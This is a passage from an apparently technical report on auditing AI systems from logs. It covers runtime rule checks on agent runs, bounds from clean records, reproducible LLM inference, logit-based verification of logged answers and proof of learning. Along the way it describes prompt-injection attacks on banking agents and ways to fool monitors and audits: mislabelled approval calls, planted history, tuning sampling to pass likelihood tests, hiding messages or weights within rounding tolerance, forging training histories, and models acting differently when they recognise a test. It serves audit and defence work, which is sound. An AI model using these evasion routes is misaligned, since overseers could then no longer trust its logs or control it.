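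"Every alarm eventually gets a response" is a liveness property, one that requires something to happen but sets no deadline. No log of a running pump can refute or confirm it, because a nurse may still answer an alarm that has gone unanswered for three hours when the log ends, and the next alarm may go unanswered even if nurses have answered every one so far. Adding a five-minute deadline makes the rule a safety property, and patients need the deadline anyway.

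*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks rules on language-model agents, including "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". The tool can't refute this rule while the agent is working, so it waits until the agent has finished to give a definite answer. An auditor therefore has to know whether a log ends because the task ended or because someone copied the file while the agent was still running.

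### Rules that compare several runs

Some requirements concern how runs relate to each other. Suppose a hospital requires the pump to treat patients equally, whichever ward they are in. If $x(\pi)$ stands for the sensor readings in run $\pi$ and $d(\pi)$ for the doses, the rule is

$$\text{for all runs } \pi, \pi': \quad x(\pi) = x(\pi') \;\Rightarrow\; d(\pi) = d(\pi').$$

No single trace can break this rule, because any sequence of doses is acceptable if other patients with the same readings got it too. Computer scientists call such a rule a hyperproperty, and Bollig's notes mention monitors that read several traces together. One pair of traces can refute the rule, but no number of matching pairs can confirm that it holds for pairs nobody recorded.

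The auditor may find no pairs, because two patients hardly ever produce identical readings for a whole night. The auditor could accept readings that are nearly the same, but would then have to justify how much difference to allow. A cleaner test is to run the same readings through the software twice and change only the ward. Many language models give different answers to the same question by chance, so with these models two different answers don't show unequal treatment. The auditor has to compare how often each answer occurs over many runs.

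### Where the rules come from

A monitor can only check the rules someone gives it. Engineers often get these rules from a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways a system could hurt someone and work back to the conditions that would prevent each one. If they miss a hazard, the monitor may have no rule for it. For the pump, "the patient receives too much drug" leads to the hourly limit, and "air enters the vein" might lead to a rule that the motor stops within a second of the bubble detector's signal.

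Policy documents are another source of invariants. A hospital's policy may state that two nurses must approve certain drugs, and someone has to turn that into a formula over logged events. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language models can do this automatically. That would save a lot of work, but the auditor still has to compare each formula with the policy. A model could turn "two nurses must approve" into "two approvals must appear in the log", which one nurse could satisfy by approving twice. Elkoussy and Perez avoid the translation by writing their rules in terms of the tools the agent can call.

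A program can also search past traces for patterns that have always held and propose them as invariants. This can find conditions nobody thought to write down, but it can also propose bad habits as rules. If the nurses on a ward have always silenced alarms within ten seconds without looking at the patient, the program could propose "staff silence every alarm within ten seconds" as an invariant. The monitor would then flag a nurse who took a minute to check the patient. Other patterns hold only by chance in the recorded traces. If no patient last year needed more than 6 units at once, "no dose exceeds 6 units" will look like an invariant, even though a larger patient may need more.

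Elkoussy and Perez also derive the rules for their experiments from traces, but they know those traces are correct because a program generated each one by carrying out the procedure properly. A hospital has no traces of its real work that are known to be correct in this way. For an audit, mined rules are best treated as hypotheses for someone who knows the ward to check, and the evidence package should record where each rule came from.

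### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose the log is complete and the monitor finds no violation in $n$ hours. If violations occur independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

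After 10,000 hours without a violation, the auditor can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 0.0003 per hour. That still allows between two and three violations per pump per year. With one violation in those hours, the bound would be about 4.7 divided by the number of hours, or 0.00047 per hour.

An auditor can't practically confirm very low violation rates from traces. Aircraft engineers use a target of one failure in a billion hours for the worst failures, and supporting that rate would take about 3 billion hours without a violation. One pump would need about 340,000 years to record that many hours, and 10,000 pumps would need 34 years. This limit has been known since at least 1993, when Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, made the argument for safety-critical software. Kalra and Paddock made it for self-driving cars in 2016.

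Even the modest figures depend on conditions that are easy to miss:

- **Independence.** A pump that spends 1,000 hours on one stable patient meets much the same situation again and again. Those hours provide less evidence than 1,000 hours spread over many patients.
- **Coverage.** If the log misses one violation in ten at random, the bound rises from $3/n$ to $3/(0.9\,n)$. If the same fault that causes overdoses also stops the logger, a clean log gives no bound at all.
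- **Unchanged software.** An update can introduce a fault that the old version didn't have, so the count has to start again. With monthly updates, even 1,000 pumps collect only about 720,000 hours per version, which supports a rate of about 4 in a million per hour.
- **Unchanged conditions.** Ten thousand clean hours with adults say little about newborns.

A developer can argue that the hours logged before an update should still count because the update changed only the screen's colours. That may be right, but the auditor has to check this claim about the code separately from the log. For very low failure rates, a proof about the guard is more promising than a longer log.

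### Rule checkers for language-model agents

Kekatos and colleagues tested runtime verification on recorded runs of language-model agents, without running any agents. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action: destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or operating a device or changing its settings. They used the monitor MonPoly, or an equivalent program of their own, to check three public collections against these rules. AgentDojo contains runs in which someone hid instructions in the material an agent reads. STAC contains attacks built from steps that look harmless one at a time. R-Judge contains agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

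| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, runs by GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | The collection has none |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

A false-positive rate of 29% is far too high for blocking actions automatically, though it might be acceptable for choosing which runs a person should read. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97% of successful attacks but also 79% of harmless runs, because moving money is a normal part of a banking agent's work.

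Temporal logic also contributes little to the detection figures. No AgentDojo run contains an approval, because the user sends only one message, at the start. The rule "no transfer without prior approval" therefore flags every transfer, as a simple list of risky words would have done. None of the three collections records real times either, so Kekatos and colleagues could test rules with time limits only on logs they had written themselves.

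The gap seems to come from these collections, not from agents in general. In τ-bench, a collection of conversations in which users can answer the agent, 1,039 of 1,980 runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything. An auditor who wants to check approvals should therefore make sure, before recording starts, that the system gives people a chance to approve and logs their decisions.

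Rules that use a run's earlier steps did better where the data allowed it. In one pair of banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The harmless run pays a supplier who appears in the past transactions, while the attack pays an account that appears only in an email. The final calls look alike, so a monitor has to check the earlier steps to tell them apart. On GPT-4o's banking runs, a rule that flags a transfer only when the payee is unknown lowered the false alarm rate from 44% to 24%, but also lowered detection from 79% to 70%. Only 25 of those runs were harmless, but across 700 harmless runs by many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

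Such a rule relies on the history being true, and an attacker may be able to write part of it. Planted text could cause the monitor to treat an unknown payee as known. Kekatos and colleagues stopped the attack they tested by trusting a payee only if the name came from a lookup that the agent had actually made. They don't claim that this stops other attacks.

Before the monitor can run, a script must classify each logged event, and this step caused some of the errors. The script classified tools by words in their names. One of the words for an approval was "ack", which also occurs in "Slack", so some calls to the messaging service counted as approvals. Together with a similar mistake, this had lowered detection on AgentDojo from 70.1% to 61.6%. In one STAC attack, the agent called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted the data. The monitor raised no alert because it counted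 the call as an approval. As Ferrando warns, a model's statement that something is approved isn't evidence that anyone approved it.

The monitoring step was very reproducible. Four programs flagged the same 347 STAC attacks: MonPoly, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness, an independently built monitor, and the researchers' own program. But all four read the same list of events, prepared by a script, so their results would still have matched if the script had misread a call. A second auditor should also repeat the preparation from the raw log.

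Other systems apply rules while the agent works. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 types of task, with 360 runs per model in each setting. When their tool blocked rule-breaking calls and warned the model, five of the seven models followed the procedure better, and the weakest models improved the most. Two strong models did slightly worse. A stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations, was the worst setting for four of the seven because the models had no chance to recover.

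Elkoussy and Perez score each run by the weighted share of rules the agent followed. The score is useful for training, but an auditor shouldn't rely on it. If ten rules had equal weight, a pump that broke only the hourly limit would still score 90%.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports the best results of this group. Its system, Agent-C, reached 100% conformance and 0% harm on several benchmarks. These figures cover only the rules and tasks in those benchmarks, and even there they don't establish that the true rate of harm is zero. A system that causes no harm in 300 independent runs could still have a true harm rate as high as 1%.

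### The invariants in Proof of Execution

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, start from the design of the system that produces the trace. They work for the company AlphaBitCore. In their design, a planner, which may be a language model, proposes actions. A gateway allows or denies them, a separate component carries them out, and a recorder signs the log. A "contract" fixes in advance what the agent may do and for how long. After the run, a program checks that the trace is well formed and that five invariants hold:

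1. A valid approval under the contract comes before every action that has an effect.
2. Each such action also has its own approval from the gateway, which covers that type of action and comes before it.
3. Nothing that follows from a denied request leaves a lasting effect.
4. The signatures, hashes and order of the log are intact.
5. The recorded software versions, settings and inputs match the hashes in the log.

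If a hospital's agent asks to delete a patient record and the gateway refuses, a later log entry showing that the request was carried out violates the third invariant. If the deletion happened but wasn't logged, the trace can still satisfy all five invariants.

Rhodes and Kang state this openly, as one of seven assumptions. Two are cryptographic: nobody can forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash. The other five are that nobody has compromised the gateway, that nobody has compromised the recorder, that the trace contains every effect, that the system has declared everything its behaviour depends on, and that the recorder's clock never runs backwards. If the gateway and recorder are sound, they prove that

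$$\Pr[\text{a bad run passes}] \;\le\; \text{negligible} + \epsilon_{\text{trace}} + \epsilon_{\text{dep}} + \epsilon_{\text{clock}}.$$

The first term covers broken cryptography, and the others are the chances that the trace is incomplete, that a dependency is undeclared, or that the clock fails. If an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that some action wasn't logged, the risk from the formula is at least 5%, however strong the signatures are.

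They also propose making the trace complete by giving only one component the credentials needed to change anything and requiring it to get a signed receipt from the recorder before each change. The pump's motor would not turn until the logger had confirmed the entry, so the pump could not have delivered the unlogged 3 units at minute 40. But a broken logger would then stop the drug, which could be more dangerous for some patients than a gap in the log. A hospital may reasonably prefer a pump that keeps working and sounds an alarm when the logger fails.

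The test results are preliminary. A prototype on one computer added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. The checker rejected every trace in 10,000 trials with actions that bypassed the gateway and 10,000 with altered records, and it accepted every unmodified trace. Rhodes and Kang say this shows that the mechanism works, not that it is secure, because the invariants reject such traces by design. They didn't test it against an attacker who had stolen a signing key.

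### Harms that fit no rule

Rhodes and Kang also point out that a run can be valid under its contract and still be harmful, because the contract may allow the wrong things. The pump's hourly limit has the same weakness.

Many of the harms that language models cause come from the meaning of what they write. Kekatos and colleagues' rules caught fewer than a quarter of the unsafe records in R-Judge. They missed the others mostly because the harm was bad advice, false information or private details in a reply. About 29% of the STAC cases were also harmful because of their content. A check that doesn't interpret the text of a logged message can't distinguish advice to double a patient's dose from advice to drink more water.

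A partial answer is to label the text and apply rules to the labels. TemporalGuard, a system described in *SoK*, turns the messages in a conversation into true-or-false statements and checks rules against them. An auditor could test a rule such as "after a user mentions chest pain, the assistant recommends urgent care in its next reply". The monitor applies the rule exactly, but labelling errors can make its verdict wrong. If the labelling program misses one in five mentions of chest pain, the monitor will miss those cases too, so the auditor has to measure the error rate on conversations that people have labelled by hand.

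A narrow rule from Elkoussy and Perez requires every name, file path and number in an agent's answer to appear in something the agent looked up during the run. For a hospital's agent, this would catch an invented blood pressure reading but not a real one taken from the wrong patient's file.

Rules about intentions are even harder to check. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) notes that a monitor can observe a language model's outputs and a few internal signals, such as probabilities, but not its full reasoning. An auditor can check the rule "The agent never sends a false dose to the pharmacy" against the prescriptions, but can't check "The agent never tries to mislead the pharmacist" this way, because a false dose in the log could be a lie or a mistake.

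## Re-running the system offline and getting the same result

Re-running the system can reveal that a log came from different software than the developer named, even if the log is complete and breaks no rule. The pump runs one compiled program on one type of chip, so an auditor who feeds in last year's sensor readings, clock times and settings should get exactly the same 52,560 doses, and a single different dose needs an explanation. But a language model may answer the same question differently when nobody has changed anything, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence that the software was different.

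### What counts as the same result

Before the re-run, the auditor should choose how closely the results must match. The strictest standard is identical output, where every dose or word has to match. A looser standard allows a tolerance. If the pump's network calculates a dose of 1.20000 units on its own chip and 1.20001 on the auditor's computer, the two sides can agree beforehand to ignore differences below 0.001. The loosest standard requires only the same statistical conclusion. If a hospital's agent refused an improper request to delete records in 97 of 100 test runs, a second auditor should find a similar rate, even if no two transcripts are alike.

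The choice of standard depends on the claim being audited. "This model wrote last Tuesday's advice" requires one of the first two standards, because a similar refusal rate can't show which model produced a particular answer. The third standard is enough for "The agent refuses at least 95% of improper requests."

### What the package needs for a re-run

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
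| Weights, with their hash | The auditor tests another version of the model |
| Code, including the program that runs the model, with its version and settings | The same weights behave differently in another program |
| Numerical libraries and precision | Numbers round differently |
| Type and number of processors | Additions happen in a different order |
| Sampling settings and random seeds | The auditor can't separate chance from a real change |
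| Full prompts, including the developer's standing instructions | The model gets a different question |
| Tool responses, with their times | The agent works from different facts |
| Scoring program | The same answers get different scores |
| Original outputs and scores | The auditor has nothing to compare with |

The audit package should specify the program that runs the model as well as the model itself. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) ran the same weights of a Qwen model in two common programs, and the results differed about as much as when they deliberately stored some of the model's working memory at lower precision. They left it to the user to decide whether such a difference is acceptable. The package should also specify the scoring program and, if a second language model grades the answers, that model's weights, prompt and settings.

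### Why a model changes its answer at temperature zero

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest logit, so the same question should get the same answer.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) tested whether Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, gives the same output every time it is run on the same prompt. The researchers asked it about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

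The variation comes from other people's requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch because this is faster, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), divide the work differently for different batch sizes. In a large batch, one processor core might add up all 1,000 numbers for a request. In a small batch, the kernel might split them among four cores, 250 each, so that none is idle, and then add the four results. As in the earlier example with $2^{53}$, a different order of additions can give a different total.

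The difference usually has no effect unless two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. After that, the model was continuing a different sentence, so every later token could change as well.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects test scores. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answer to the same problem varied by about 9,000 tokens. Two honest auditors with different machines could easily report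 scores ten points apart. The accuracy of the two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by less than two points on the same test.

These figures are for BF16, a common 16-bit number format. On another set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the DeepSeek model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in the more precise 32-bit format.

The two groups disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same numbers each time, and attributes the change to batch size instead. That would be better for auditors, because nobody could record thread timing, but a developer can record batch sizes or write kernels whose results don't depend on them.

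### Making the answers repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab did the latter. Its "batch-invariant" kernels add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The kernels are slower than the standard software. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the kernels and 42 seconds after some tuning.

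LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode. The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) gives an example in which a single request that needs repeatable results forces the whole batch onto slower kernels and cuts the server's throughput by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why companies use such modes mostly for debugging and verification. The logs an auditor receives from a commercial chatbot therefore probably weren't produced in one.

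Higher precision also makes harmful rounding rarer, though it doesn't rule it out. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that LayerCast is still slow because the processor has to read 32-bit weights at every step. It proposes a faster method that should give the same results on different types of GPU, which would help an auditor who doesn't own the developer's hardware. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a repeatable shape, so that most of the fast kernels can stay in use.

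Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer a mode for repeatable output. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as beta and lists the models tested with it. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes its mode as providing "fully deterministic inference", though it is off by default.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Vosti*. They changed the batch, split long prompts into pieces of different sizes, reused stored work from earlier prompts, and compared text generated one token at a time with the same text read all at once. After each change, they checked whether every logit was the same to the last bit. The table adds up their 784 comparisons per model. Where it gives two figures, they tried two versions of the kernel for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones.

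| Software and mode | Exact matches, Llama 3.1 8B | Exact matches, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 784 and 784 | 209 and 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 784 and 402 | 291 and 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, so an auditor should check that list before relying on the mode. A mismatch in the last bit of a logit often doesn't change the wording of the answer. But the weak result for SGLang with Llama is a problem for auditors, who usually check a logged answer by processing the whole text at once. Nearly all the mismatches in that result were between text processed this way and the same text generated one token at a time.

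Qin and colleagues' own program, Vosti, has a machine-checked proof of repeatability as well as tests. One part of the proof covers how the program schedules requests and stores earlier work, and the other covers the kernels. The auditor still has to trust the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU code. The proof also doesn't establish that the answers are right, since a program could repeat the same wrong calculation every time. Vosti is slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang.

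None of these modes helps with a log that the developer recorded without them. To repeat such a run exactly, the auditor would need to know how the server batched the request with other users' requests, and developers rarely record that.

### Checking a logged answer against the stated model

An auditor can instead check whether the logged answer is close enough to what the stated model would have produced. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, she feeds the model the prompt together with the logged answer, rather than having it write the answer again. At each position, she computes which token the model would pick next given the logged text up to that point. This keeps one changed token from altering the rest, so a mismatch at token 103 doesn't affect the comparison at token 104.

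In their tests, over 98% of tokens matched. If the auditor had let the model generate its own answer, and each token had an independent 98% chance of matching, a 300-token answer would match in full only about 0.2% of the time. Processing existing text is also three to five times faster than generating it.

The method works at temperatures above zero if the developer logs the random seed. Many programs choose the token $i$ with the highest value of $\ell_i + T g_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the logit, $T$ the temperature and $g_i$ a random number derived from the seed. With the same seed, the auditor gets the same random numbers. The score for a logged token $t$ is the gap between the best value and that token's value:

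$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t).$$

Suppose a hospital's agent recommended a dose of "5", but the auditor's calculation gives "6" a value of 7.31 and "5" a value of 7.30. Rounding could explain that gap of 0.01. If the value for "5" were 2.30, the gap would be 5.01, and the auditor should suspect a different model, different settings or an edited log.

One token rarely settles the matter, so the auditor averages the scores over many tokens. She compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs on trusted machines. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models with up to 30 billion parameters:

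- Compressing the weights to 4 bits, which saves money but can make answers worse, was almost perfectly detectable within 300 tokens.
- Compressing only the stored working memory, to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.
- On the largest model, the default score missed two small changes when the honest runs came from a mixture of hardware. One was a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The other was a bug that picked at random between the two likeliest tokens 1% of the time.

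The default score detected both of those changes when the auditor's hardware and software matched the provider's, which is a good reason to record the hardware type. The evaluation focused on thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches. An auditor who checks 1,000 honest batches at that rate can expect about ten false alarms, so a flag should lead to a longer test before any accusation.

If the developer didn't keep the seeds, the auditor can measure how likely the model is to produce the logged tokens. To detect some changes, this test needs five to ten times as many samples as one that uses the seeds, and a provider can fool it. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a model with compressed weights until the average likelihood looked right, and the test then did little better than chance.

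The developer can also store a small fingerprint of the model's internal values with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues' version detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. *TOPLOC* (2025) uses similar records and reports that it caught every change of model, prompt or precision in its own experiments. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold didn't work for subtler changes such as compression.

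Fingerprints show that the model processed the text, but someone else may have written it. This weakness matters more in an audit than in a dispute about service quality. A developer could replace harmful advice with harmless advice, run the model over the new text, and store fingerprints that match. A comparison that uses the seed is much better at catching this, because the seed would seldom select the invented words. The seed must be fixed before the model answers, or the developer could search for one that fits the false text.

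The developer can also commit to the evidence when the system answers. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model at the start. With every answer, it sends the user a commitment to the logits, which it keeps for random audits. Storage takes about one kilobyte per token even for the largest public models, so a million answers of 500 tokens would need about 500 gigabytes. The provider may delete the data after a set period if nobody requests an audit. A hospital would want that period to be longer than the time it takes to notice an injury.

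### What can hide inside the tolerance

A threshold wide enough to accept honest rounding also accepts some deliberate changes. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how many in *TAO*. They ran models on four types of GPU, recorded how far each operation's results differed, and set the tolerance at three times the largest difference. They then attacked their own system by altering intermediate values within the tolerance, trying to make the model choose a different answer.

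None of the 1,250 attacks on each model succeeded, and none of the 1,000 honest runs raised an alarm, though a more inventive attacker might do better. Attacks succeeded more often when Yao and colleagues derived the tolerance from rounding theory. With a bound that holds in all but rare cases, up to 2.4% succeeded on the language model Qwen3-8B. The guaranteed worst-case bound never flags an honest developer, but it may be far too loose to catch a dishonest one, since up to 58.6% of attacks succeeded under it on BERT-large, an older text classifier.

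A dishonest operator can also use the remaining leeway to hide messages in its choices between nearly tied tokens. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a check of this kind would make smuggling a model's weights out through its answers at least 200 times slower, but wouldn't stop it.

One word may matter more to a patient than the average score of the whole answer. In the example with values of 7.31 and 7.30, somebody could change "6" to "5" in the log without noticeably raising the average score of a 300-token answer. An auditor should therefore check separately the scores of the few tokens that state a drug, a dose or a command. If two candidates for one of those tokens are nearly tied, recomputation can't establish which one the model chose, and only a commitment made at the time or a second log can.

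The report should also state the smallest change the check could have detected. "Consistent with the stated model; would have revealed 4-bit compression but not a temperature of 1.1" is more useful than "verified".

### Re-running training

Some claims are about how a model was trained. For instance, the first claim that OpenAI set out for Apollo was that training did not reward subversion. To check such a claim by re-running the training, the auditor needs the training data in their original order, the code, the random seeds, and the program that scored the model's attempts.

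An auditor could repeat the whole training of the pump's network in minutes, but repeating a frontier model's training would take about as much computation as the original, which is too much for almost any auditor. Training is also harder to repeat exactly than answers are. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a common step in training often uses additions whose order depends on which core finishes first, while the kernels that produce a language model's answers don't need them. One standard way to avoid these additions in that training step takes 40% more arithmetic.

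In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning, a check that takes less computation. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the data used in between. The auditor picks some intervals, repeats the training steps from the weights saved at the start of each, and checks that the result is within a set distance of the next saved weights.

Saving training states takes a lot of storage. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 1.2 terabytes per saved state if the training software keeps 12 bytes for each parameter, so 1,000 states would fill over a petabyte. Sampling is also unlikely to catch a small deception, as with deleted log entries. A random sample of ten intervals from 1,000 would include a single false one only 1% of the time.

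More seriously, the tolerance allows forgery. In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues showed how to construct a false training history for an existing model with much less computation than training the model had taken. They adjusted the supposed training data so that repeating each step would give a result within the tolerance of the next state in the false history. In 2023, Congyu Fang and colleagues, including Jia, reported that the scheme was even easier to fool than Zhang's group had shown. They concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

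If training can be repeated exactly, an auditor doesn't have to allow for small differences between the original and the repeat. In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh trained models in higher precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results, and recorded which way they rounded in borderline cases. Using those records, a second machine with a different type of GPU reproduced the training exactly. They did this for GPT-2, which is tiny by 2026 standards. For a frontier model, an auditor can realistically repeat only a few intervals of training and inspect the data and scoring code directly. These checks may reveal that training rewarded deception, but they can't confirm the whole training history.

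### Why agents are hardest to repeat

An agent's behaviour depends on more than its weights. Suppose a hospital's agent looked up drug interactions on a public website in March, and the site has since corrected an error. The same model may give better advice when re-run in October. The developer should therefore store the full text of every tool response when the agent receives it, not only its hash. During the re-run, a small program returns the stored responses instead of calling the live tools.

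Replaying recorded responses works only while the agent makes the same requests. If it searched for "warfarin aspirin" in March and now searches for "aspirin with warfarin", the package has no recorded response to return. If each step had a 2% chance of a different request, only about 36% of 50-step runs would follow the recorded path to the end.

Two kinds of test avoid this problem. In the first, the auditor checks each step separately, as in the check on logged answers. To check step 20, for example, she gives the model the recorded history before that step, including the tool responses, and tests whether the model would have produced the logged step. No tool has to run, and a mismatch doesn't affect the check of step 21. This test can confirm that the stated model wrote the requests and answers in the log, but not that the tool responses were genuine.

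The second is to let the agent act freely in a copy of its surroundings, such as the hospital's database, that is restored before each run. The auditor can then see what else the agent might have done. The auditor can copy a database but not the whole web, so the agent may need a limited set of saved pages. A request for a page outside that set should end the run or appear in the report as a gap. If the auditor has a language model invent the missing page, the agent's next step shows only how it responds to the invented page.

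Other agents make a system harder to re-run because agents respond to each other. The auditor can show one agent the recorded messages from the others, but the others won't react if it writes something new. Recorded messages are enough to check single steps. To learn how a group behaves, the auditor has to re-run the whole group many times.

The model may no longer be available when an auditor wants to re-run it. In the August 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents, the main model had already been deactivated and encrypted. Before an audit starts, the developer can agree to keep an encrypted copy of the weights, and the software that ran them, for as long as anyone may rely on the findings. The developer also has to specify who can order the copy to be unlocked. If the developer offers a successor model instead, the re-run only provides evidence about that successor.

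Even when the model is available, the developer may not let it leave the premises. The auditor can then bring the prompts, stored responses and scoring program to the developer's machines, have the weights hashed there before and after the test, and take away the results. This protects the weights but weakens the offline audit, because a second auditor can't repeat the work from the package alone, so the contract should reserve the same access for them. Cryptographic proofs may eventually make the visit unnecessary for some computations.

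A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Recorded requests from real use are harder to recognise as tests than invented ones, provided that the auditor leaves them unchanged and sets the clock to the original date, since a request from March in an environment dated October would reveal the test. The auditor can also compare the re-runs with the original logs. If the agent skipped a permission check in 4% of real cases but in none of 500 re-runs of similar cases, the re-runs differ from real use in some way, and one possible explanation is that the agent recognised the test. Equal rates would be reassuring, but they wouldn't rule out recognition in a rarer and more dangerous situation.

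### Repeated runs in place of exact repetition

When no single run will repeat, an auditor can still check how often something happens. Suppose the developer reports that the hospital's agent completed a task correctly in 90 of 100 runs, and the auditor gets 84 of 100. For two sets of $n$ runs with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is approximately

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

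The interval for the difference here runs from about −3 to 15 percentage points. The auditor can't call the developer's figure wrong, but hasn't confirmed it either, because the true rate could be 15 points lower. If the developer and the auditor had each done 1,000 runs, with both rates unchanged, the interval would run from 3 to 9 points, and the auditor could report a real difference.

The two sides should therefore agree beforehand on the largest difference they will accept. If that is 5 percentage points, the result counts as confirmed only when the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and 5. At success rates near 90%, this takes about 280 runs on each side even if the two observed rates are identical. A finding of "no significant difference" from a handful of runs doesn't meet this standard, and a developer who wants to pass has an incentive to propose a small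 test.

Yuan and colleagues recommend running a model many times with randomness switched on and reporting error bars, instead of running it once at temperature zero. When they tested the DeepSeek model on AIME'24 in BF16, the average score over 16 such runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points between set-ups, which fell to 0.4 points with 64 runs. The improvement was smaller for some other combinations of model and format. They note that the test has only 30 problems, so one answer can move a score by more than three points.

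Running the same 30 problems more times also doesn't show how the system performs on other problems. Repeated runs on one case aren't independent, just as the pump's hours with one patient weren't, so the auditor should calculate the interval from the variation between cases. If the claim covers several types of hardware, the auditor has to run the system on each type.

The package must include every run, including those that crashed, and the number of runs must be fixed in advance. Otherwise, a developer whose agent succeeds 90% of the time could make 20 sets of 100 runs and submit the best set, which would typically have a success rate of about 95%.

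Rare failures need separate treatment because re-running a case may not reproduce them. Suppose an agent deletes a patient's record in one of every 200 similar runs, and the log shows one such deletion. An auditor who repeats the case 20 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it happen. If the log is genuine, that one deletion still refutes the claim that the agent never deletes records, even if nobody can reproduce it.

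## Auditing from a single submission, without questions and answers

In a non-interactive audit, the auditor can't ask the developer why a re-run doesn't match the log. The auditor also can't ask questions the developer couldn't prepare for, even though such questions can expose a false answer with very little work.

### Why an unexpected question helps

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a developer reports that the product of $A$ and $B$ is $C$:

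$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\10&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row of $C$ should be 4 and 4. An auditor can discover this by redoing the multiplication, but the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds described a test in the 1970s that takes less computation. The auditor picks a vector $r$ and checks whether $A(Br) = Cr$.

- With $r = (1,1)$, both sides equal $(8,18)$, so the false product passes.
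- With $r = (1,0)$, the left side is $(4,10)$ and the right side is $(5,10)$, so it fails.

This false product passes whenever the two entries of $r$ are equal. If the auditor sets each entry to 0 or 1 by a coin toss, that happens half the time. A false product of any size passes at most half the time, so its chance of passing tests with 20 independent vectors is at most one in a million. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, each test takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to recompute the product by the standard method.

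The test is useless if the developer knows $r$ beforehand. For example, a developer who expects $r = (1,1)$ can pass with any matrix whose rows have the right sums.

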